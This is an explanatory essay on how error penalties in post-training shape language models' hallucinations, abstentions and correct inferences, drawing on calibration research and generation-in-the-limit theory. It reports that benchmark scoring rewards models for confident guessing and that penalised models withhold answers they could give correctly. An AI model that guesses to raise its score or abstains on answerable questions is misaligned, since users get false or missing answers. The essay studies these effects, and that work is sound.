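# How post-training affects what language models can infer beyond their training data

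## What does it mean for a language model to go beyond its training data?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of this output, both true and false, appears nowhere in the training data. When the model lacks knowledge, it may produce a fluent false statement, called a hallucination. Developers try to train models to hallucinate less, for instance by deducting points for every wrong answer. But a true conclusion that no document contained also goes beyond the training data, so penalizing hallucinations may discourage such conclusions too. Whether it does depends on what the training changes in the model and on how the conclusion goes beyond the data.

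### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, which means recovering a probability distribution from samples. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a base version of Llama 3.1 received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

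Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same method as pre-training to different text. Developers assemble requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. According to Lambert, this mostly teaches format. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt with Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

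Preference training works on whole responses. People compare two responses to the same request, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. This stage supplies negative examples as well as positive ones, so it can make a confident falsehood less likely if raters dislike it.

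Reinforcement learning with checkable answers replaces human preference with a test. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers must also decide how to score failed attempts and abstentions. A model abstains when it declines to answer because the answer is uncertain or the question has none. This differs from a safety refusal, where the model declines a request judged harmful. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses points, the loss is called an error penalty. Its size sets the answer threshold, which is the probability of being correct above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

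### Arbitrary facts, implied conclusions and harder cases

Extrapolation means producing an answer that is neither stated in the training data nor closely similar to anything in it. The word covers at least three activities, and a model can succeed at some of them only by luck.

A model can fill in an arbitrary fact that the data left open. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of their first author, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. No rule leads from a stranger's name to a birthday, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast such facts with systematic ones like 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen that pair of numbers, because it can learn the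 rule. A guess at the birthday can be right only by luck. (Few real questions are quite so pure. A name may hint at a country or a decade of birth, and then a guess can do somewhat better than chance.)

A model can also draw a conclusion that its training data supports but does not state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with invented labels such as "City 50337". Each of the five hidden places had 5,045 training examples, none of which named the place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The models beat the baseline with no distances in the prompt and no written-out reasoning. They had inferred that City 50337 was Paris from the distances, which together determine the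 answer. The ability was inconsistent, and weaker in GPT-3.5 than in the larger GPT-4. In another of the study's five tasks, where the model had to work out mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline overall but failed to learn certain functions. In the city task, the models estimated distances less accurately for cities closer to the hidden place than those in the training set. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the finding that models fine-tuned to show a certain behaviour can describe it when asked.

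A model can also go beyond its training data by solving new variants or harder cases of a familiar task. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then tested them on problems that took 11 to 20. They distinguish this extrapolation in depth from extrapolation in breadth, where the calculation stays the same but the setting changes, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. A model can solve the longer problems without guessing, since a procedure that works for ten steps can also work for fifteen. To rule out lucky guesses, Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step also matched the reference solution. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems, tests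 larger departures from familiar tasks. Some of its problems require combining two methods learned separately, such as finding common divisors and finding the roots of a polynomial, and others require dropping a habitual method for a different line of thought.

Evidence from pre-training data supports distinguishing between recalling a fact and reusing a procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) searched 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training text for the documents that most influenced two models' outputs. For factual questions, those documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they usually did not contain the answer but showed how to do that kind of calculation, in formulae or code.

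It is hard to show that a commercial model has extrapolated, because developers pre-train on huge collections of web text that nobody can fully describe. An inference that looks new may already have been somewhere in that text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue built their own training data to avoid this problem, and the invented label in the Paris experiment matters for the same reason. Claims about what deployed models infer beyond their training data deserve more caution than results from either of these set-ups.

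### Why one mechanism gives both hallucinations and correct inferences

If the training text contains no errors, a model that only repeated sentences from it would never make a false statement, and neither would a model that always produced "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that both fail at the task of pre-training. New text from the same source will contain sentences that were not in the training data, and a model that gave them zero probability would predict that text badly. A good predictor must therefore give some probability to text that was not in its training data. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the share of future cases that fall outside the sample. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model that gives every string some probability will also hallucinate with some probability, so the open question is how often.

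The reserved probability goes to text that fits the patterns of the sample. After "City 50337 is in", the patterns favour "France". In an eleven-step problem, they favour the next valid step if the model has learned the procedure. After a stranger's name and "was born on", they favour a date, but barely favour any one date over another. The model still produces a specific date, as fluently as it would a birthday that appeared a hundred times in its training text.

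Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, produced both with a single training procedure. They fine-tuned five open models on statements about fictitious people. The statements gave one fact about every person, such as a city of residence, and a second fact, such as a language, about one person in five. The models had to supply the second fact for everyone else. When the link between the facts was real (people in Paris speak French), the models inferred that Raul, a Paris resident whose language was not in the training data, speaks French. When the researchers had invented the link, such as one between a person's country and a programming language, the models still tended to apply it and concluded that Raul codes in Java.

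The effect was stronger for the real link than for the invented ones. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. Across the five models, the expected answer's average rank ranged from 0.00 to 0.13 for the real link and from 0.15 to 4.55 for the invented links. A random ordering would give 4.5. Huang and colleagues think that knowledge from pre-training strengthened the effect for the real link. The word "hallucination" is also open to some dispute here. The training data paired each country with one programming language, without exception, so Java was the best guess the data allowed. It counts as an error only because, in the world, where people live does not determine which language they code in.

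*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) studies how irrelevant text in a prompt misleads language models. It traces the errors to a two-level process in which a model selects an abstract class of answer and then a member of that class. It concludes that this kind of generalisation involves more than memorisation but is not reliably correct.

If a model produces true and false extrapolations through the same step, training that only weakens that step will reduce both. Training can reduce the false ones and keep the true ones only if the model has some other signal of which extrapolations are likely to be true.

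### Calibration, coverage and risk

Calibration, the usual measure of that signal, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and about 30% of the statements that a model rates at 30% should be true.

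An imaginary model answers 100 questions and gives a confidence for each answer. It gives 40 answers with 90% confidence, and 36 of them are right. It gives another 30 with 60% confidence, of which 18 are right, and the last 30 with 20% confidence, of which 6 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated and gets 60 answers right in total. If it had the same 60 right but gave 90% confidence for every answer, it would be badly overconfident. If it gave 60% for every answer, it would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which questions to decline. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

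Two further measures describe what happens once the model may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. Risk is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly. With the first model, three policies give these results:

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
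| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 70 | 54 | 16 | 70% | 23% | 6 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40% | 10% | 24 |

Risk falls from 40% to 10% although the model has learned nothing, and 24 correct answers never reach users. Some of those could be sound inferences that the model made with only moderate confidence.

A single score hides the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first model has far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second has far more right answers (72% against 4.95%). We can't tell from these figures which model judges its own answers better, since the second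 might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares risk at equal coverage, where a model can lower its risk only by giving better answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

### Two versions of the worry

The strong version of the worry is that post-training changes the parameters so that the model can no longer infer the correct conclusion, however one asks. The weak version is that the model keeps the ability but stops using it. For example, it could still work out that City 50337 is Paris, but it replies that it does not know. A user sees the same abstention in both cases, but the remedies differ. A developer may be able to undo the weak effect with a different prompt or a lower answer threshold, whereas restoring a lost ability requires new training.

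The weak version looks more natural under what Lambert calls the elicitation view of post-training, a common view: most of a model's potential comes from pre-training, and post-training draws it out. For example, the Allen Institute for AI once raised a small model's average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. If post-training mainly selects among existing behaviours, it should be more likely to hide abilities than to destroy them. But Lambert thinks the view probably holds only for light post-training. DeepSeek used about 5% of its compute for R1 on post-training, and developers have since greatly increased the amount they use, so the elicitation view can't settle whether the weak version is right.

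It is also easy to mistake a model's refusal to answer for inability. In the Paris experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, baseline models without the special fine-tuning often refused to answer, which made their scores artificially low, so the researchers had to construct a stricter comparison.

We can tell the two versions apart by comparing the model's accuracy on the questions it now declines with its accuracy on those same questions before post-training. Measuring its current accuracy requires forced answering, which means making a model answer a question it would otherwise decline. Suppose post-training moves the imaginary model from the top row of the table to the bottom one. It now declines 60 questions, of which it used to get 24 right. If it still gets about 24 right when forced to answer, the weak version is correct. If it does no better than blind guessing when asked in several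 ways, that would support the strong version. A score of 12 would suggest that each version is partly correct.

The earlier score is essential because a sensible model declines questions it finds hard. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), forced answers were right 10.94% of the time, against 53.84% for questions the model chose to answer. That gap shows that the model chose sensibly what to decline, but not whether training had reduced its ability. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to the weak version, in which an error penalty stopped models from answering questions they could demonstrably still solve.

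The choice of questions matters as much as the baseline. A model forced to guess a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, both before and after post-training. A test built on arbitrary facts like this would therefore show no lost ability even if the strong version were true.

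## Why might a penalty for wrong answers suppress correct inferences?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer still has at least one candidate with some chance of being right, and giving that candidate has an expected score above zero. Abstaining scores exactly zero, so a guess is always better, even when its chance is 1 in 365. (This argument doesn't depend on the paper's other main result, a lower bound on errors after pre-training.)

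The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so a preference for guessing can carry over into the models people use.

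Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same complaint about the accuracy figures that dominate leaderboards. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, they found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors.

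### From a penalty to a threshold

The 2025 paper proposes keeping the existing benchmarks but deducting points for errors, and telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. That confidence target determines the size of the deduction.

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and L the error penalty. If the model answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is p − L(1 − p), and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore pays when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). This is the answer threshold. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 4.5 at 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. Going the other way, a target of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its own formula gives 3, which is the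 figure in the 2026 paper.)

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule for pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate it in terms of penalties: the system should decline when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 1/(1 + L) for declining, this gives the same threshold as before. With L = 3, the penalty for declining is 1/4, so the system declines when its chance of error is above 1/4.

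A developer could set a maximum risk or a minimum coverage instead of a penalty. Franc and colleagues prove that either target leads to the same kind of policy as a penalty does. The best system answers when its chance of error is below some cut-off and declines when it is above, so it withholds the least probable answers first.

The imaginary model from the previous section, which answered 100 questions at 90%, 60% or 20% confidence, shows how the best policy moves as the penalty grows:

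| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −120 |
| Answer at 60% confidence or more | 54 | 16 | 54 | 38 | 6 | −18 |
| Answer only at 90% confidence | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 18 |

With no penalty, the model should answer everything. With a penalty of 1, it should drop answers that have a 20% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 or 4.5, it should also drop answers that have a 60% chance, although most of those are right.

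*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports experiments that trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics under penalties of different sizes. The model initially got 70.1% of its answers right. By the formula, answering and abstaining are equally good at that accuracy when the penalty is 2.34. When the researchers set the penalty a quarter higher, which put the threshold at 75%, the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it still answered 94% of test problems. When they set the penalty at four times 2.34, which put the threshold at 90%, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another. In both runs, the model had stopped answering the training problems by step 80, even though about four in five of its answers had been right. A model that applied the rule to each problem separately would have kept giving the answers it was over 90% sure of,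 but gradient training doesn't always produce that policy.

### The value of an unlikely guess

Suppose a model has a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, the expected score for proposing the hypothesis is −0.8 with a penalty of 1, −2.6 with a penalty of 3 and −3.95 with a penalty of 4.5. Abstaining scores higher in all three cases, so each penalty discourages the model from proposing the hypothesis.

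Suppose a laboratory has an unexplained result. A correct explanation is worth 100 units to it, and checking a proposed explanation uses 5. Proposing a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being right then gains the laboratory 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5 units on average. If the model proposes twenty such hypotheses, the checks use 100 units, and on average two hypotheses are right, which is worth 200. The laboratory should want to hear any hypothesis with more than a 5% chance of being right.

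The two calculations disagree because they use different ratios of loss to gain. In the laboratory, a right hypothesis yields a net gain of 95 after the check and a wrong one loses 5, so the appropriate penalty is 5/95, or about 0.05. A penalty of 1 would be appropriate where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

For other questions even a penalty of 1 is too low. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. In the 2025 paper they accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but call this impractical because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty above zero would fit that ranking.

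Training with one fixed penalty sets the same ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the value of a right one for every use. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as a common set-up in recent work on abstention. *TIAR* (2026) raises a related objection to a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% however hard the questions are. Its alternative varies the reward for abstaining with the model's record on the question, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This adapts the training to difficulty, but a question's difficulty doesn't determine how much a right answer matters to the person asking.

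The laboratory example assumes that someone can check the hypothesis and will do so. If a reader takes the guess as fact, the loss from a wrong one may be far greater than 5. The example also assumes that the 10% is accurate, since a hypothesis with a true chance of 1% would lose 4 on average. These conditions are easier to meet for a computer program that someone can run than for medical advice to a person who can't verify it. The example therefore supports a low threshold in some settings, but not removing the penalty everywhere.

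The rule applies to recalled facts as well as inferences. A model that was 95% sure that City 50337 is Paris could still say so, but it would have to withhold a birthday it only half remembered. The rule therefore suppresses correct inferences that the evidence supports only moderately. Many new hypotheses probably belong in that group, at least before anyone has tested them.

### When confidence falls faster than accuracy

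So far we have assumed that the model knows how likely its answers are to be correct. If it underestimates that likelihood, a penalty can suppress correct inferences even when the confidence threshold for answering suits the user perfectly.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. It faces 100 unfamiliar questions and would get 80 of them right, but because they look unlike its training data, it is only 60% confident in each answer. It therefore abstains on all 100 and scores zero. If it had answered them all, it would have gained 80 points and lost 60, for a score of 20. The model loses these points because it is underconfident, since its actual accuracy of 80% is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold below 60% would allow these answers, but it would also allow answers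 to other questions where the model's low confidence is justified.

Researchers in pattern recognition encountered this problem long ago. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports an advantage in classifying remote-sensing images. Similarly, a language model could have a lower threshold for the kinds of question on which its confidence is too low. A developer would first have to identify those kinds, but measurements are scarcest for truly unfamiliar questions.

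Results on factual questions suggest that models answer too often rather than too rarely. In early 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring stated in each question. At scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were so overconfident that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. However, SimpleQA mostly asks for facts that a model either has learned or hasn't, and a model can be overconfident about those while being underconfident in its conclusions on an unfamiliar problem. The result is evidence against a general claim that models are too cautious, but it doesn't show how confident they are in their own inferences.

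### Stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues answer the objection that one penalty can't suit every use by proposing that the prompt state the confidence threshold. A laboratory could ask for any hypothesis with more than a 5% chance of being right, and an elevator company could ask only for answers more than 99% likely to be right. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting its behaviour, whereas with an unstated penalty it would have to be always right. The researchers call this adjustment behavioural calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

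Models already respond to such instructions to some extent. In the 2026 tests, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. GPT-5-mini changed far more when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini. So it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly, and a sentence in the prompt was enough to recover those answers. But the model gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions and only about 6 more correct ones, which implies that roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. A user who can check answers quickly might still want them.

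The same tests show that a safeguard against wrong answers can also reduce correct ones when the prompt doesn't state the scoring. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without stated scoring, this lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36% but raised its average score with a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.21. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the researchers replaced abstention with a choice of the better answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 51%. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the score from 0.22 to 0.26.

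Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A company could set one in the standing instructions for its own application, but a general-purpose assistant may get questions about acronyms and elevator limits in the same conversation, which call for different thresholds. When the prompt doesn't give a threshold, the model uses whatever threshold it learned in training. Stating a threshold also doesn't correct poor confidence estimates. The model that gave 60% confidence to answers that were right 80% of the time would still abstain at a stated threshold of 75%.

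### Labelling a guess as a guess

The penalty scheme counts each response as right, wrong or an abstention, but a person who gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being right can also offer it as a long shot. The reader can then decide whether to check it, and is usually better placed than the model to judge how valuable a correct hypothesis would be. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues recommend partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. In their 2026 paper, they leave the scoring of phrases such as "I would guess" to future work.

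Che and colleagues compare the error penalty with an existing method in which the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The score is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 10% hypothesis, reporting 10% scores 0.91 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.27, so the model does best by reporting its actual confidence and has no incentive to withhold the hypothesis. But this score measures only how well the model rates its answers. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would get a perfect 1, so developers need a separate reward for right answers.

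The usefulness of a confidence label also depends on how people read it. Kalai and colleagues warn that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than giving it to users who ignore low-confidence labels. A precise label can also be awkward, as in their example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Answering "I don't know" loses almost nothing when the question is about a birthday, but it would withhold the laboratory's hypothesis, which was worth checking.

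## Must a model that avoids falsehoods also miss truths?

Developers choose the error penalty, so they can change it if it suppresses too many correct answers. But some mathematical results suggest that, whatever the penalty, a model could stop making false statements only by giving up true ones. These results come from two lines of theory, one on how often a base model must hallucinate and the other on how much of the truth a generator can cover if it has to stop making errors.

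### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where. They assume that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that the data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The bound depends on the missing mass, the share of future facts that the training data lack. A standard estimate is the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. If half the documents in a large sample state a fact found in no other document, about half of the next documents will probably state a new fact.

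With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million posts about lunches, half of which state a fact that no other post does, and there are a million possible false statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so at least 49% of the statements a perfectly calibrated model generates about lunches must be hallucinations.

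Calibration in this theorem compares how often the model generates statements with how often they occur in real text, whereas the usual measure compares stated confidence with accuracy. In the example, unseen facts make up about half of future text, so a calibrated model must devote about half of its output to unseen statements. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false. A model that only repeated its training data would have a miscalibration of about 0.5, which would reduce the theorem's lower bound on falsehoods to about zero. Post-training can also lower the bound by making the model state unseen facts less often than they occur in text. The model could still report its confidence accurately when asked.

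A model that stopped making up what people ate for lunch would lose only about one true statement for every million false ones. Kalai and Vempala also exclude systematic facts, such as arithmetic, from the bound, and they note that a model might hallucinate less even about lunches if many people ate predictably.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

In their 2025 extension, Kalai and colleagues connect generation to a yes/no task called Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and has to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that generated almost only valid statements, at about their natural frequencies, would do well at this task. Bad classification therefore implies bad generation:

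error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one probability cut-off. For birthdays that never appear in the data, no classifier can do much better than chance, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the error rate can be close to 100%.

The extension also covers questions and abstentions, which the earlier theorem left out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms are small when there is enough data. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they come to about two percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model is about 18%. The bound is nearly tight, since the researchers describe a calibrated algorithm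 whose error rate stays close to the share of facts seen only once.

Is-It-Valid also covers errors with other causes, and some of these can be fixed without losing any truths. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reliably counts letters and finds the single D. But even a better model can't work out a birthday that appears nowhere in its data, so it should abstain.

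Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but apart from arithmetic it would never go beyond its data. The example doesn't show how far an error-free generator could go beyond its data.

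### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study that question as a game between an adversary and a generator. In this theory a "language" is any infinite set of strings. We can think of each language as the set of all true statements in one possible world. The generator knows a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that we can number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. The game goes as follows:

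1. The adversary secretly picks a language K from the list.
2. At each step, the adversary reveals one string from K. It can use any order and repeat itself, but every string in K must appear eventually.
3. After each reveal, the generator outputs a string. Nobody tells it whether that string belongs to K.
4. The generator succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to K and are strings that the adversary has not yet revealed.

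In Gold's 1967 version of the game, the player must name K. Gold proved this is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable list of languages.

The generator can succeed because it doesn't need to identify which language is K. Suppose every candidate is a sequence of equally spaced whole numbers, and the adversary reveals 5 and 8. The spacing must be 3 or 1, so 11, 14 and 17 belong to every candidate that fits. The generator can continue this sequence forever without risk of error, and without determining whether K also extends below 5. These outputs resemble the conclusion that City 50337 is Paris, which the training data supported but did not state.

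Other lists guarantee fewer new strings, or none, so the generator has to risk invalid outputs. At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method takes the first t languages on the list and keeps each one that contains all the revealed strings and lies inside every earlier language that also contains them. The kept languages are nested, and the method outputs a new string from the innermost one. From some finite step on, K is among them, and every language further in contains only strings from K, so the outputs are valid. But the generator never gets confirmation that it has reached this point. It may keep moving to smaller languages forever, which keeps its outputs valid but can confine them to an ever narrower part of K.

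### What caution costs in a small example

An invented family of languages shows how many truths the generator can miss. Each positive whole number stands for a statement. In the language All, every number is true. In the language Stop-500, only the numbers from 1 to 500 and the powers of 10 are true. Every other stopping point has a similar language. The list begins with All, followed by Stop-1, Stop-2 and so on. The adversary reveals 1 twice and then counts upwards through the true numbers.

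Once the numbers up to 500 have appeared, both All and Stop-500 fit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method selects Stop-500, which lies inside All, and outputs 1,000. Every output after the first is a power of 10. If K is All, these outputs are true, but only seven of the first million numbers are powers of 10.

A "counting" generator could instead always output the lowest number not yet revealed. This covers everything above 1 if K is All. If K is Stop-500, it wrongly outputs 501 at every step after the adversary reveals 500.

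A "one-risk" generator does better. When the adversary reveals a new highest number, ignoring powers of 10, this generator outputs the next unrevealed number above it. Otherwise, it outputs an unrevealed power of 10. If K is Stop-500, the generator wrongly outputs 501 once, then takes no more risks because the adversary reveals no new highest number.

| Generator | Share of true numbers covered if K is All | False outputs if K is Stop-500 |
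|---|---|---|
| Narrowing (Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method) | Close to 0% | None |
| Counting | Close to 100% | Endless |
| One-risk | Close to 100% | One |

The one-risk generator gives up almost nothing here, but it relies on allowing an occasional falsehood. It works this well partly because this adversary counts upwards and doesn't try to get ahead of it.

### Why complete coverage is impossible

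Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could eventually produce every true string and no false ones. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that for most collections of languages it can't. In their main setting, the training strings are random samples from a distribution that gives every string in K some probability. They set two requirements:

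- **Consistency:** as the training set grows, the probability that the generator is able to produce any string outside K, or any string from the training set, falls to zero.
- **Breadth:** the probability that the generator is able to produce every unseen string in K rises to one.

The theorem applies to collections whose languages no algorithm can identify in Gold's game, which include most of the interesting ones. For such a collection, no generator can meet both requirements if a program can decide whether any given string is among the generator's possible outputs. This condition holds for language models because it holds for every generator that produces text one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token. Later papers proved similar results without the condition. If an algorithm can identify the languages, a generator can meet both requirements. Without the breadth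 requirement, a suitable generator's chance of being inconsistent falls exponentially with the number of samples, for any countable collection.

The number languages show why breadth fails, at least against an adversary. Suppose the adversary reveals the numbers up to 500 and then only powers of 10. Because K might be Stop-500, the generator must eventually exclude 501 from its possible outputs. Once it does, the adversary reveals 501, returns to powers of 10, and waits for the generator to exclude 502. If this continues forever, every number appears and K is All, yet the generator keeps excluding numbers that belong to K.

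Both requirements are all-or-nothing. A generator is inconsistent if it gives even one false string a nonzero probability, and language models commonly give every string a nonzero probability. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider a weaker form of breadth, in which the generator may miss any finite number of true strings. Combining this weaker breadth with consistency is still impossible for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. But missing finitely many strings out of infinitely many is still almost complete coverage, so these theorems don't rule out a consistent generator that covers a large part of K.

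If the generator also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as false, however, it can achieve consistency and breadth for every countable collection. In the number languages, a single label marking 501 as false rules out All and every stopping point above 500. A generator could therefore treat K as All until such a label appeared, without narrowing its range as a precaution. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can help in this way. If so, training against falsehoods could preserve true extrapolations by showing the model where the false ones begin. But an error penalty supplies much less information than the theorem assumes, because it marks only the answers that the model gives. A model that has learned to abstain receives no feedback on the guesses it withholds.

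### Covering a fixed share of the truth

A generator that can't cover all of K might still cover a useful share. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure the share of the first N that the generator ever outputs. This share may rise and fall as N grows, and the lower density is the lowest level it keeps approaching. The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have a density of zero, as it does with the powers of 10. Kleinberg and Wei give an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors and whose output has a lower density of at least 1/8 for any countable list of languages.

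Later that year, Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the guarantee to 1/2. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows K from the start, because an adversary can always reveal the lowest string that neither player has produced and so get to about half of the strings first. By this measure, a generator that doesn't know K can eventually stop making errors and still guarantee as much breadth as one that knows K.

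An algorithm has to return to broader languages from time to time to reach a high density, as the one-risk generator does at each new high. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some lists, any algorithm that also names a language inside K as the source of its strings must keep returning to languages with a density close to zero. On those lists, the best algorithms alternate between these languages and K itself.

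The November paper also drops the assumption that every true string eventually appears. If the adversary reveals only part of K, generation is still possible, and the guaranteed density is half that of the revealed part. For example, if the revealed strings have a lower density of 60%, the generator can guarantee 30%. It could reach that density by producing only strings that the adversary eventually reveals. Incomplete data therefore need not cause endless errors, but the result doesn't guarantee that the generator will produce any true strings that never appear in the data.

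### When endless errors are necessary

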